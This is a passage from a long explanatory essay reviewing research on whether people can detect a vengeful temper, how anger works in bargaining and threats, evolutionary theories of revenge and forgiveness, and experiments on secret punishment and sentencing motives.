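The main result assumes that people of equal cunning see through each other completely, though Heller and Mohlin relax this in an extension. They also assume that good liars are always equally good at spotting lies. If everyone could fool everyone else, nobody would be able to see anyone's temper once again.

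### Can people spot a vengeful stranger?

*Predictably Angry* (van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues, 2014) is the most direct test of how well people can read each other's tempers. The researchers photographed and filmed 131 students in Tilburg who did not yet know what game they would play. Another participant then offered each student either €5 or €2 out of €9, and the student could accept the offer or destroy the whole €9. Everyone accepted the €5, but 20 of the 69 students who were offered €2 rejected it. Other participants, in Amsterdam, looked at pairs of these 69 students, one who had rejected the €2 and one who had accepted it, and guessed, for money, which was which.

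Observers who saw photographs of pairs of students picked the one who had rejected the offer 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The published version of *Predictably Angry* (2018) reports a similar result as 10% better than guessing. Observers who saw silent video clips were right 51.7% of the time, which chance could easily explain. Observers did better with the angriest quarter of the students, spotting rejecters in about 61% of pairs from photographs and 58% from video. But the evidence about the angriest students is weaker, because the software that rated anger at the offer captured only 25 faces, and van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated the other ratings from facial asymmetry.

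The students had also posed an angry face for the camera. Those who later rejected the €2 looked no angrier in these photos than those who accepted it, so how fierce a person can look on request apparently does not predict whether he will pay to get even.

An accuracy of 55% would do little to help deter cheating. Suppose that everyone trusts, that some trusters have v = 2 and the rest have no taste for revenge, and that a glance at the face sorts them with this accuracy. A partner will keep his word only if he thinks the chance of revenge is above one in four, so a glance would change his decision only if between about 21% and 29% of strangers are vengeful. With the 90% accuracy in Friedman and Singh's example, the range is about 4% to 75%. People learn more about each other from conversation and gossip than from a photograph, so 55% is a low estimate of their accuracy in ordinary life,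 but it suggests that the face alone is a poor guide to a stranger's temper.

### Anger as an act

People nevertheless respond to angry faces, as proposers did in the dollar-splitting experiment with the actress. Lawrence Ian Reed, Peter DeScioli and Steven Pinker ran that experiment with 870 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible*. They concluded in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014) that angry faces are honest signals that make threats more credible.

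The results support the claim about credibility better than the claim about honesty, because the actress was posing and never had to decide whether to reject an offer. Reed told the association that the researchers were surprised that faked anger had an effect. The effect also appeared when proposers heard that the face belonged to a "typical responder" and not to their own partner, so in that case it can't have depended on reading the partner's temper. The face may signal strength as well as determination. *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function* argues that an angry expression makes a person look physically stronger, and that the combination of strength and intent frightens people.

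Evidence from negotiation research is more mixed. Sinaceur and Tiedens (2006), in *Get mad and get more than even*, ran one experiment with a written scenario and another in which pairs negotiated face to face after one member was advised to show either anger or no emotion. In both, people conceded more to an angry opponent only if they had poor alternatives to a deal. Anger seemed to work by making the opponent look tough, and someone who can walk away has little reason to concede to a tough opponent.

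Other researchers have found this pattern repeatedly, but mostly in experiments where little was at stake. In *Tactical Anger in Negotiation*, Jang and Bottom cite a review of 142 studies, of which 85% used an actor, a computer or a similar stand-in for the angry party and only 6% tied payment directly to the outcome. They also cite Tng and Au (2014), who found that anger wins concessions only if the other side believes it is sincere.

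In *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (2013), Stéphane Côté, Ivana Hideg and Gerben van Kleef found that negotiators who faked anger faced higher demands from the other side, which trusted them less. Those who made themselves feel angry faced lower demands. This favours Frank's theory, since it suggests that people can sometimes detect fake anger and penalize it. But a mimic could still succeed if he can make himself angry for as long as the bargaining lasts, then calm down before he has to take revenge that would harm him too.

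In Jang and Bottom's own experiment, 66 pairs of people negotiated the sale of software by text message for real money. The researchers told a random group of buyers to express anger. Buyers could earn up to $2.50 extra by convincing the seller that they felt the emotion assigned to them. Of 37 buyers who tried to seem angry, 11 earned no bonus because their sellers saw little anger in them. The angry buyers ended up about 4 cents behind the neutral ones in the bargaining, a difference well within chance.

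The sellers then privately decided how much of their own money to spend on making the software work. Their spending affected the deal's value to the buyer, who never learned the amount. Buyers' anger reduced the sellers' trust and harmed this later stage, and angry buyers ended up with less. Showing anger therefore gained the buyers nothing in the negotiation and gave the sellers a reason to retaliate where the buyers couldn't see it.

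### Threats in plain words

Anger may not be the best way to make a threat. Margaret Neale, who studied the question with Marwan Sinaceur and others, told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2012) that anger was less effective than a simple threat in getting people to concede. This is surprising if anger is what makes threats credible, since anyone can easily type a threat.

The experiments in *Credible Threats* offer one explanation. In the model that Dufwenberg and colleagues use, anger depends on what a person expected, so two players can settle into a pattern where the first shares for fear of punishment or one where he grabs and the second puts up with it. A believable threat can lead them to the sharing pattern.

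Dufwenberg and colleagues could check this because the players reported their beliefs before and after each message. In the simplest game, first players raised their estimate of the chance of punishment after a threat and kept it about the same after other messages. In another version, the second player could write only after the first had grabbed once and was about to decide whether to grab again. First players in this version lowered their estimate after a message without a threat, as if they took the lack of a threat for weakness. They backed down 55% of the time after a threat and 34% after any other message. Once Dufwenberg and colleagues accounted for what the first players believed and planned, threats had no further detectable effect on what the first players did.

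Many of these threats were bluffs, since second players who had sent one punished fewer than half of the grabs that followed. A first player who cares only about money should share if he expects more than 53% to 67% of grabs to be punished, depending on the version. Defying a threat was therefore profitable on average, though first players may have defied mainly the threats that looked weakest.

First players also expected more punishment than second players planned. Without messages, first players put the average chance of punishment at 41%, close to the 38% that second players reported planning. With messages, first players' estimate rose to 60%, while second players' plans rose to only 45%. Players met strangers in each of 20 rounds, so nobody could build a reputation for bluffing, but threats became more common over the first half of the session and then levelled off. Twenty rounds may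 be too few for people to learn to ignore threats.

Dufwenberg and colleagues also considered whether a threat could backfire by angering its recipient. In their model, this can't become a settled pattern. A second player who expected her threat to provoke a grab would not be frustrated when it did, so she would take the money instead of carrying out the threat. But their game ends there, whereas the sellers in Jang and Bottom's experiment had a later chance to retaliate.

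## What are anger, revenge and forgiveness for?

The models so far give each person a fixed taste for revenge, v, which she applies to anyone who betrays her. Real people let some wrongs pass, get furious over others that did them less damage, and forgive a brother for something they would hold against a stranger for years. Someone considering wronging them therefore needs to know more than how vengeful they are in general.

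McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013) argue in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* that natural selection has given people two linked mental systems, one that produces revenge and evolved because it deterred harm, and another that holds revenge back and evolved because it preserved relationships worth keeping. They argue against the view, common among therapists, that the desire for revenge is a disease and forgiveness is the cure. They compare treating revenge this way to suppressing a cough, which may make the patient feel better although coughing is one of the body's defences.

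They define revenge as harm or a withheld benefit that comes from a mental system that evolved to deter. Shouting at a driver one will never meet again therefore counts as revenge even though it deters nobody, while a judge's sentence does not count. A single pointless act of revenge therefore cannot refute the theory. Testing it requires checking whether anger and forgiveness respond to the things that a good deterrent should respond to.

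### Putting a number on regard

Both systems depend on a quantity that the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and their colleagues call the welfare tradeoff ratio. It describes how much loss to another person someone will accept for a gain of his own. In an example from *The grammar of anger* (Sell, Sznycer and colleagues, 2017), a man whose ratio toward someone else is 1/2 will make that person lose 2 so that he can gain 1. He won't make the person lose 9 so that he can gain 4, because 4/9 is less than 1/2. A ratio of 1 means he weighs the other person's interests as heavily as his own, and a ratio of 0 means he would do any amount of damage for the smallest gain. The ratio can be negative toward enemies, which means he would give something up to hurt them.

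Nobody can see another person's ratio, but a harmful act puts an upper limit on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the farmer's neighbour saved $200 on feed by letting his cattle eat $500 of the farmer's wheat. He accepted a gain of 40 cents for each dollar the farmer lost, so his ratio toward the farmer is at most 0.4. If the farmer expected at least 0.7 from a neighbour, he gets angry. If the neighbour had saved $450, the limit would be 0.9, which is consistent with the farmer's expectation, so the farmer would have less reason for anger even though he lost just as much wheat. If a storm had blown the fence down, the neighbour would have made no choice, and the farmer could learn nothing about his ratio from the loss.

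The ratio people expect depends on the relationship. People don't resent a stranger for keeping his money to himself, and parents put up with years of broken sleep and tantrums from children who show them very little consideration.

### Being careful and being kind

A person may have two ratios toward the same individual: a monitored ratio that guides him when the other person could find out what he did and respond, and an intrinsic ratio that guides him when the other person never will. McCullough and colleagues give the example of an employee who treats a feared co-worker with great care at the office and disparages her in private. To tell the two ratios apart, one has to watch how someone behaves when the other person cannot find out. In Jang and Bottom's software experiment, buyers could not find out how much sellers chose to spend on their product, and a buyer's anger made sellers less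 generous.

Revenge raises only the monitored ratio. If the farmer makes the neighbour lose more than the $200 he gained, and the neighbour expects the same thing to happen next time, he will keep the gate shut, even if he likes the farmer no better. He also has to recognize the loss as a response to what he did. The sociologist Linda Molm analysed five laboratory studies in which pairs of people could reward or punish each other 250 times in a row. Partners rewarded each other more when they punished in response to punishment or withheld rewards, and less when they punished regardless of what the other had done. This fits Hirshleifer's argument that anger at what a person does can deter him, but ill will toward the person himself cannot.

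But retaliation may lead the neighbour to strike back or to stop doing the farmer favours. If he lends the farmer a tractor every harvest, and the loan is worth $2,000, a lawsuit that saves $500 of wheat a year could be a bad bargain. In this theory, forgiveness is a way to win better treatment without retaliating. The victim gives up revenge, makes clear that the act hurt him, and shows that he is willing to continue the relationship if the offender doesn't do it again. He is trying to raise the offender's intrinsic ratio, so that the offender treats him well even when unobserved. Someone who holds back only out of fear has not forgiven in this sense.

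Victims can also put up with the harm when it is too small to be worth a quarrel, or avoid the offender when revenge would not work and the relationship isn't worth saving. McCullough and colleagues propose that the choice between revenge and forgiveness depends mainly on the victim's estimates of how valuable the relationship will be and how likely the offender is to do it again.

### Anger as bargaining

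Aaron Sell, Tooby and Cosmides had already proposed a closely related theory of anger in *Formidability and the logic of human anger* (2009). They call it the recalibrational theory because they think anger evolved to make other people reset their ratios. Anger starts when someone's behaviour reveals a lower ratio than the angry person feels entitled to. She then bargains for better treatment by threatening to harm the offender or to stop helping him.

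The usual course of a quarrel fits this idea. According to Sell and colleagues, angry people seek out the offender and demand to know why he did it. Most quarrels never turn violent, and those that do tend to begin with threats, escalate gradually and stop if one side backs down. A sincere apology usually ends the anger, even without compensation. This makes more sense if anger serves to change how the offender will behave than if it serves to recover a loss.

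Pinker compared passion to a doomsday machine, which goes off whatever happens next, but on this view an angry bargainer stops when she gets better terms. Deterrence fails if anger gives way whenever a person stands to lose by taking revenge. The theory avoids this problem if anger depends on lasting facts about a person, such as her strength, and not on what she would lose by each act. McCullough and colleagues hold something like this view. They think that emotions reflect what benefited our ancestors on average, and can therefore drive people to acts that lose them money now, such as turning down a low offer in an ultimatum game.

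Together, the two theories predict that:

- people who can do more harm, or withhold more help, get angry more easily;
- a harm causes less anger if the offender gained a lot by it, or did not mean to harm that person;
- victims forgive more readily if the relationship is valuable and a repetition is unlikely.

### Who gets angry

The 2009 paper tested the prediction about bargaining power on American students. UCSB's Center for Evolutionary Psychology, where the theory originated, explains that stronger men could do more harm in ancestral conditions, while more attractive women had more benefits to offer. According to *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model*, the men in the study with more upper body strength were more prone to anger, had been in more fights, felt entitled to more and reported winning more of their conflicts. Among women, attractiveness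 predicted all of these except fighting, and strength predicted none of them. The same paper describes a study of Aka hunter-gatherers in which people of both sexes with greater upper body strength had a reputation for anger among their peers. This result is useful because it doesn't rely on strong people's self-reports. *The importance of physical strength to human males* (Sell, Hone and Pound, 2012) reviews other studies that link fighting ability to a lower threshold for anger.

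Differences between the sexes fit the bargaining theory less neatly. McCullough and colleagues cite research in which women were nearly a standard deviation less vengeful than men and half a standard deviation less physically aggressive. They attribute both differences to strength, since 99.9% of women have less upper body strength than the average man. But the same research found women no less prone to anger. The theory can explain that only if women's other sources of power, such as allies who would fight for them, make up for the difference in strength.

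These are all correlations, so they do not show that natural selection tied anger to strength. A boy who is big for his age may simply learn in the playground that losing his temper gets him what he wants.

In a commentary published with McCullough and colleagues' article, Sell reports that stronger men are angrier and more aggressive but no more given to brooding over wrongs, which most people would regard as central to vengefulness. He suggests that people who lack the power to bargain instead come to hate the offender and look for quiet ways to harm him, such as gossip or sabotage. He thinks hatred evolved to weaken or get rid of people whose existence is harmful, so an apology doesn't end it. Another commentator, Michael Potegal, points out that ordinary anger seldom lasts more than half an hour, so revenge that takes months to plan needs some other motive to sustain it. If they are right,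 some of what people call revenge is not a deterrent, because the victim of secret sabotage never learns what he is being punished for.

### What makes an offence worse

The idea of a ratio also predicts that if two people suffer the same loss, the one whose offender gained more will be less angry. Equity theory, which explains anger as a reaction to unfair shares, predicts the opposite, because a bigger gain for the offender makes the outcome more unequal.

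Sell and colleagues tested this with a story about a pay phone. A classmate pushes in front of the reader to make a call, and the reader misses the bus. The reader then learns that the call saved the classmate's winning lottery ticket, worth $1,000 in one version and $5 in the other. The researchers gave the story, with small local changes, to 951 people in the United States, Australia, Romania, India and Turkey. In all five countries, readers' anger changed more favourably when the ticket was worth $1,000. The difference between the versions ranged from 0.39 standard deviations in Romania, a modest effect, to 1.15 in the United States, a large one.

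Sell and colleagues also tested this with 63 Shuar villagers in the Ecuadorian Amazon, who live by hunting and gardening and have no police in their villages. Women imagined a visitor had taken their cooking pot without asking, to brew a drink for either the president of the Shuar Federation or the visitor's husband. They were much less angry if it was for the president. Men imagined a visitor had taken their chainsaw, either to clear a tree blocking the truck home or to cut firewood. They were about equally angry in both cases. Sell and colleagues suspect firewood matters too much to the Shuar to count as a small benefit. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result.

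In another story, a prankster puts a banana slug in someone's lunch on a class trip. He does it on purpose in both versions, but he knows whose lunch it is in only one. People judged that the victim would be angrier if the prankster knew, as expected if anger is about one person's regard for another. Sell and colleagues also asked how offenders would defend themselves. Participants in all six cultures favoured excuses the theory predicts: the damage was small, the benefit was large, or the offender did not know who would suffer.

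The experiments show that people in very different societies share an understanding of what makes an offence insulting. They are weaker evidence of how strongly real victims react, because all of the anger was imagined.

### Whom people forgive

The tests of forgiveness come closer to real injuries. *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness* (Billingsley and Losin, 2017) reviews three of them. In the first, more than 350 students in romantic relationships described the most damaging thing their partner had done to them in the past three months and how they felt about it. They also said how they would respond to imaginary betrayals. Students who thought their partner was likely to hurt them again were less forgiving of both the real offence and the imaginary ones. Those who valued the relationship more were more forgiving of the real offence but not of the imaginary ones. These links remained after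 the researchers controlled for how serious the offence was, how committed the students were and how forgiving they were in general.

The causation behind these correlations could run the other way, because people who have already forgiven someone may come to value the relationship more and worry less about the future. To test this, researchers in the second study randomly assigned more than 400 people online to think of someone who was either valuable to them or not, and then to dwell on either the exploitative or the harmless side of the relationship. Value and safety both increased forgiveness. The effect of value was larger when the person seemed safe, as the theory predicts, since there is little point in preserving a relationship with someone who will keep doing harm.

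The third study followed 337 people for three weeks after someone close to them had hurt them. When offenders apologized or made amends, victims came to see the relationship as more valuable and a repetition as less likely, and both changes were associated with more forgiveness. But the combination of value and safety had no extra effect this time, so that part of the prediction has mixed support. McCullough and colleagues also describe an earlier study that tracked victims for 100 days. It found that those who valued the relationship forgave faster, even after allowing for how close they felt to the offender. All of these studies relied on victims' reports of their own feelings, and none checked whether they retaliated.

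Other findings show that victims look for signs of what the offender will do next. An admission of guilt without remorse or compensation can make them less forgiving, perhaps because it confirms that the offender meant to do harm. An apology is easy to fake, so it works better when backed by something like repayment or the surrender of weapons. Blushing also helps, as Frank would expect, because few people can blush at will.

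Evidence from different cultures is thinner. In another commentary, the psychologists Johan Karremans and Reine van der Wal report that people forgive those close to them more readily in both individualist and more collectivist cultures, though the link between closeness and forgiveness varies in strength. They also found that 11- and 12-year-olds forgave friends more readily than they forgave other children, but only if they had good impulse control. The urge to retaliate seems to come first, and forgiving seems to take effort even when the relationship is worth it.

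### Did revenge evolve for this purpose?

Some commentators accept most of these findings but reject the explanation. The economist Herbert Gintis asks why people take revenge when nobody will hear of it and they will never meet the offender again. McCullough and colleagues answer that our ancestors lived in small groups where such encounters were rare, so a habit that evolved there now misfires among strangers. Gintis objects that people today cooperate more when their reputation is at stake, which suggests they evolved to notice when it is. He adds that hunter-gatherers often act anonymously, for example by hiding a kill from the rest of the camp, and that prehistoric people traded, married and fought well beyond their own band. He thinks people absorb the norms of their community and take revenge when they feel morally wronged, whether or not it deters anyone.

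In reply, McCullough and colleagues describe the yellow-bellied marmots of Colorado, which have met no wolves since the 1930s but still stop feeding and run from life-sized pictures of wolves. Running from a picture does the marmots no good, but it makes sense as a defence against the wolves of the past. They add that if most dealings used to be repeated, people may have evolved to assume that any dealing will be repeated. But they leave it to other scholars to assess Gintis's evidence about prehistoric life, and the marmot example doesn't support their argument if one-off dealings were common in prehistory too. This is less of a problem for Frank's theory, which predicts some pointless revenge, but his theory requires strangers to recognize a vengeful temper.

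The anthropologists Colin Holbrook, Daniel Fessler and Matthew Gervais agree that anger evolved to deter, but see no need for a separate revenge system. People can already predict what others will do, weigh losses against gains, learn local customs and look after their reputations. Anger, and in the longer term hatred, could draw on these general abilities, while fondness or fear could restrain anger. McCullough and colleagues answer that general abilities don't explain why people respond to harm with harm, since someone could look after her reputation by staying cheerful when others rob her. They add that if several abilities combine to deter harm, natural selection must still explain the combination.

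Andrew Dellis and David Spurrett propose a simpler explanation, a general tendency to repay both help and harm in kind. They would be more inclined to believe in a revenge system if, for example, brain damage left some patients able to return favours but not injuries. McCullough and colleagues cite no such patients. They reply that deterring harm and encouraging help are different functions, and that research benefits from keeping them apart. Dellis and Spurrett also object that a ratio can't determine how much revenge is enough. By such a ratio, someone who would pay $1 to make an enemy lose $10 should also pay $1 million to make him lose $10 million, whereas many ancient laws set a fixed penalty for each offence. McCullough and colleagues do not answer this in their reply, though their theory implies that revenge must take away at least what the offender gained.

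Revenge is nearly universal. McCullough and colleagues cite a survey of 186 societies by Ericksen and Horton (1992), in which 90% either practised feuding or personal revenge or had formally outlawed it. An evolved system would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary learning, since people everywhere have to deal with others who harm them. The two explanations' predictions would differ most where revenge no longer benefited those who took it. A learned habit should fade there, and a potential offender could wait for it to fade, while an evolved taste for revenge would persist and keep threats credible.

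The economist Don Ross thinks McCullough and colleagues are wrong to begin with two people and add society later. He sees forgiveness as a public institution that people then borrow for private use. He argues that "I forgive you" would be cheap talk between two isolated people. In a society the words mean something because they include a promise to stop spreading blame, and gossip is the most common form of revenge. McCullough and colleagues reply that Ross, who gives shame a large part in his account, confuses the feelings that make people act with the reasons those feelings evolved. This doesn't really answer him, because he also makes a historical claim that cultures, rather than genes, developed the practice of forgiveness.

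Animal behavior is some evidence against him. Chimpanzees, wolves and domestic dogs have no institutions, yet they make up after fights, mostly with partners who are valuable to them. But Dellis and Spurrett note that among primates the former aggressor usually makes the first move, whereas in human forgiveness the victim gives something up. So the animal evidence is better support for an evolved interest in repairing valuable relationships than for an evolved system for forgiving.

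## Do people take revenge to deter, or because it is deserved?

Suppose a neighbour lets his cattle into the farmer's wheat, then emigrates and leaves a haystack for an agent to sell in the spring. The farmer could pull the cover off the haystack one night so that the hay spoils, and the neighbour would blame the wind. Would the farmer do it, even though it would deter no one?

Frank's argument suggests that an angry farmer would take revenge even if his neighbour mistook the loss for bad luck, because an angry person shouldn't stop to consider whether the offender will learn anything. The theory of McCullough and his colleagues suggests that the farmer would be less keen, because a loss that looks like bad luck deters nobody. Several research groups have tested this by letting people take money from an offender who will never find out about the punishment.

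### Punishment the offender never notices

Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, studied 111 young men in Zurich, who each played 54 games with different partners. In each game the man and a bystander each had 5 Swiss francs, which they could entrust to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money by a number between two and six, and the trustee sent back none, a quarter or half of it. The man then got another 5 francs, and each franc he spent on punishment took 2 francs from the trustee.

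In some games the trustee would receive a message saying whether the man had punished them. In others they would not, and they couldn't work it out from their earnings, because they never knew how much money they had started with. In a further set of games a computer decided how much the trustee sent back. The design separates three motives, depending on when a man punishes a trustee who returned nothing more than one who returned half:

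| Motive | Trustee will learn of the punishment | Trustee will never learn of it | A computer made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Yes | No | No |
| Retribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spite or dislike of inequality | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The men punished even in secret. They spent more on hurting trustees who had returned nothing than on hurting fair ones, and more than they did when a computer had made the same choice. But they punished more often, and spent more, when the trustee would learn of the punishment. The effect of unfairness on their spending was 0.99 when the trustee would find out and 0.74 when the trustee would not, on a standard measure of effect size where 0.8 counts as large. Secrecy therefore weakened revenge but did not come close to eliminating it, so neither version of the theory is right on its own.

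Crockett and colleagues note that some men may have spent more on open punishment because they liked the idea of the trustee reading the bad news, not because they wanted to deter. The men's stated motives only partly predicted their spending. Those who said they punished to deter spent more when the trustee would find out (a correlation of 0.42), but those who said they wanted retribution spent no more than the rest on secret punishment (0.02). Few men admitted to wanting retribution, which they rated at 1.75 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.06 for deterrence. People seem not to know, or not to say, how much they want to hurt someone who has cheated them.

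Crockett and colleagues count vengefulness as a form of retribution, but comparing victims with observers helps to separate it from other retributive motives. The men also punished trustees who had cheated the bystander, even in secret, though the evidence for this was weaker. They spent more on secret punishment when they were the victims themselves. When a computer made the choice, victims and observers punished about equally, so the difference seems to come from being cheated and not just from losing money.

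*Folk Retributivism and the Communication Confound* (Nadelhoffer, Heshmati and colleagues, 2013) found that people were no less likely to punish in secret. In its experiments, one player could deduct money from another, and an observer could then reduce the first player's bonus. Observers were no less likely to do so when the player did not know that the bonus existed. Only one of the three studies used real money. It divided 180 people among five groups, only two of which could punish. If the groups were equal, each had about 36 people, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference. Punishing also took nothing from the observers' own pay, and none of them was the victim. Crockett and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they compared each man's choices with his own choices in other games, which makes a difference easier to detect.

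### Throwing away one's own money

Experiments can also make revenge useless by letting it hurt only the avenger. In the impunity game, a variant of the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps his share. Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, found that 30–40% of responders rejected unfair offers in this game, compared with 60–70% in the ordinary ultimatum game. The rate was about the same when the proposer would never learn of the rejection. Yamagishi and colleagues took this as evidence for Frank's idea that emotions commit people to acts that leave them worse off.

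But rejecting an offer in the impunity game hurts only the person who rejects it, so a commitment to reject deters nobody. Frank's farmer wants to hurt his neighbour, and burning his own barn would not satisfy him. If many people do reject offers in the impunity game, they must want something other than revenge. In a later paper, *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (2012), Yamagishi and colleagues found that people who rejected unfair offers were no more cooperative or trustworthy in other games than people who accepted them. They suggested that people reject such offers to avoid accepting an inferior status.

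Other researchers have found that such rejections are rare. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023), Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues had 156 students in Utrecht play 48 games, half of them as proposers and half as responders. In each game the proposer offered either an even split or an 80–20 split in his own favour, and only the responder knew whether they were playing the ultimatum game or the impunity game. Responders rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and only 6.5% in the impunity game, although they reported more anger in the impunity game. That anger was fairly mild, and they reported it from memory after the last game. Electrodes on some responders' faces picked up slight frowns at unfair offers, but frowning did not predict rejection.

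The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Buskens and colleagues point out that Yamagishi and colleagues fixed the offers in advance or showed responders only unfair ones, so responders may have doubted that a real person had made them. In the Utrecht experiment, the students were all in the same room and made real offers to one another, so the 6.5% is more convincing evidence of how people respond to offers they believe in.

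Buskens and colleagues conclude that people reject offers because of preferences about other people's payoffs, not because of emotions. Their evidence is strong against the idea that anger makes people ignore consequences altogether, but the commitment theory doesn't depend on that idea. In Friedman and Singh's model, vengefulness is itself a preference about another person's payoff, and a vengeful person would take the money in the impunity game because refusing it hurts nobody else.

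The ultimatum games in Utrecht also come close to a test of secret revenge. Proposers learned only their total earnings after all 48 games, so they never found out which offers responders had rejected. Responders still gave up money to punish a third of the unfair offers.

### Sentencing strangers

People who want to deter crime should want harsher penalties for crimes that are harder to detect, while people who want offenders to get what they deserve have no reason to care about the odds of detection. In a hypothetical case where a fraud brings in $1,000 and the police catch one fraudster in ten, the fine has to be more than $10,000 to make the fraud unprofitable on average. If the police catch every fraudster, a fine just over $1,000 is enough.

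In the first experiment in *Why Do We Punish?* (2002), Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson asked 336 Princeton students to recommend punishments for imaginary crimes. Some read about a man who dumped toxic waste to increase his profits, and others about an embezzler. The researchers varied how blameworthy the offender was, and also either how hard the crime was to detect or how much publicity the sentence would get. Students gave the more blameworthy offenders a severity of 5.4 out of 7, or slightly more than a year in jail, and the less blameworthy ones 4.1, or several months. Detection and publicity made no significant difference.

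In a second experiment, with 329 students, Carlsmith and colleagues made the contrasts sharper. Checks showed that the students noticed how hard the crime was to detect, but they again ignored it when choosing a sentence. The researchers then explained deterrence and just deserts to 96 of them and asked them to sentence the offender twice more, once according to each. When students tried to give the offender what he deserved, they chose almost the same sentence as before, 3.7 compared with 3.8. When they tried to deter, they chose 4.8. They raised the sentence whether the crime was easy or hard to detect, so they seem to have understood "deterrence" to mean harsher punishment.

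A third experiment, with 351 students, showed that people's stated aims can differ from their decisions. The students said they supported both deterrence and deserved punishment, and they wanted a company to spend more on preventing future embezzlement than on catching the embezzler. But they wanted more spent on prevention when the embezzler's motives were worse, and did not want more spent when the crime was harder to detect.

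An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), bears more directly on McCullough's theory. Participants gave longer sentences for more serious offences, but the offender's likelihood of reoffending did not affect the sentence. Victims in the forgiveness studies, by contrast, were less forgiving of partners they expected to hurt them again.

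The difference may come from who was judging. The students had lost nothing and would never meet the offender, and McCullough and his colleagues don't count a judge's sentence as revenge. The sentencing experiments therefore show what ordinary people think wrongdoers deserve, but they are weaker evidence of what victims want. They also suggest that people who say they want harsher laws to deter crime often want retribution.

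### Other people's wrongs as a warning

If people punish because they think wrongdoers deserve it, the victim's identity shouldn't matter much. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016) argue in *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* that it matters a great deal, and that people punish offences against strangers mainly because they infer from these offences how the offender would treat them personally.

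In the first experiment, with 119 people, one player divided $10 with a second. A third player, the punisher, could spend up to $5 to reduce what the divider kept, by 20% for each dollar spent. If the divider gave nothing away, 55% of punishers were willing to spend at least a dollar. Punishers also guessed, for money, how the divider would choose between a sum for himself and $20 for someone else, which is a way to measure the welfare tradeoff ratio. They assumed that a divider who was stingy with the second player would care just as little about the punisher. This was reasonable, since dividers who gave the second player less also tended to value the punisher less (a correlation of 0.43).

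The second experiment, with 395 people online, compared the effects of the two kinds of information. Each divider split a separate dollar with each of three other people, giving each either 10 or 50 cents. Punishers who knew only how the divider had treated others punished him more if he had treated those people badly. Punishers who knew how he had treated both them and one other person responded mainly to their own treatment, which had an effect seven times as large as the other person's. The effect of the other person's treatment was small enough to be due to chance, though with about 100 punishers the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

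Most theories would predict that people care more about their own losses. It is more telling that a stranger's bad treatment lost most of its influence once punishers knew that the divider had treated *them* well. Someone who believed in retribution would still have punished him, and so would someone who wanted to look fair-minded, because punishing on a stranger's behalf with no complaint of one's own is a good way to show fairness.

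The result also casts doubt on whether Crockett's observers punished for retribution. In those games a computer decided what the trustee returned to the observer, so the observer's only clue to how the trustee would have treated him was how the trustee treated the bystander. Some of the punishment that looked like impartial justice may therefore have been self-defence.

### Wanting the offender to know why

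In *Hamlet* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the avengers make sure the villain learns why he is being punished. Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, point out that in most such stories the villain dies moments later, so he can't apply the lesson. They tested whether ordinary people also want offenders to know why they are being punished.

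An avenger might want the offender to end up with less, to suffer, or to understand why he is being punished. In a preliminary study, 194 people imagined that a partner had left them to do 85% of the work on a shared job for equal pay. They could then cut the partner's surprise bonus of $1 and choose whether to send a message. Of the participants, 87% cut the bonus, and the average cut was 76 cents. Of those who cut it, 63% sent a message that gave the partner's unfairness as the reason. Among those who took the whole dollar, 72% gave that reason and 23% sent no message. One person who sent nothing wrote that the partner did not deserve an explanation.

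The main experiment had 1,959 participants. In the set-up, which Molnar (2019) described in a talk, two people were each paid $1.50 to complete 50 tedious on-screen tasks between them, and one of them chose how to split the work. Both available splits were unfair, leaving the other person 40 or 45 tasks, so the experimenters could study unfair treatment without faking it. The other person, who did not know what the options had been, could then cut the first person's $1 bonus.

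Molnar and colleagues found that punishers cared what the offender believed, apart from how much money he lost or how bad he felt. Some people who would otherwise have punished harshly accepted a milder punishment if it let them tell the offender why. They also report that a wish to make the offender behave better in future could not explain this preference.

Molnar and colleagues found very little evidence that people wanted the offender merely to suffer, which seems to contradict Crockett and colleagues. Much of the disagreement is over the word "retributive". Molnar and colleagues use it for the desire to make an offender feel bad, and they class a secret cut in the offender's money as a concern for fair shares. Crockett and colleagues call the same secret cut retributive if it is larger when a person, rather than a computer, caused the unfairness. Both groups found that people will take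 money from offenders in secret but prefer the offender to know.

That preference makes sense if revenge evolved to deter, since offenders can't learn from a loss they don't understand. McCullough (2015) wrote in a blog post, *What Does Revenge Want?*, that "revenge wants deterrence". Molnar's result suggests that avengers want something slightly different, to be understood. People who wanted this would usually have deterred others, whether or not they meant to.

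### How a desire for justice could deter

All these experiments are about motives, meaning what people want when they punish. McCullough and Frank also make claims about function, meaning the effect that caused the motive to spread. The two can differ. Krasnow and colleagues give the example of men who are aroused by women they know to be using contraception, which is no reason to doubt that sexual desire evolved for reproduction. Similarly, a person may take revenge only because he thinks the offender deserves it, even though the desire for revenge evolved because it protected his ancestors.

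Deterrence may even require people to want revenge because it is deserved, since people who punished only to deter would not punish a neighbour who was about to emigrate. So the theory that revenge evolved to deter is compatible with the behaviour of the students who ignored detection rates and the men in Zurich who paid to hurt trustees in secret.

Secret revenge can still have some deterrent effect. In Friedman and Singh's trust game, a partner who betrays a vengeful truster loses v/c whether or not he knows who was responsible, so he would keep his word if he expected the loss. Crockett and colleagues make a related point about evolutionary models in which punishment makes cheats less successful, and so less common in the next generation, even if they don't know they were punished.

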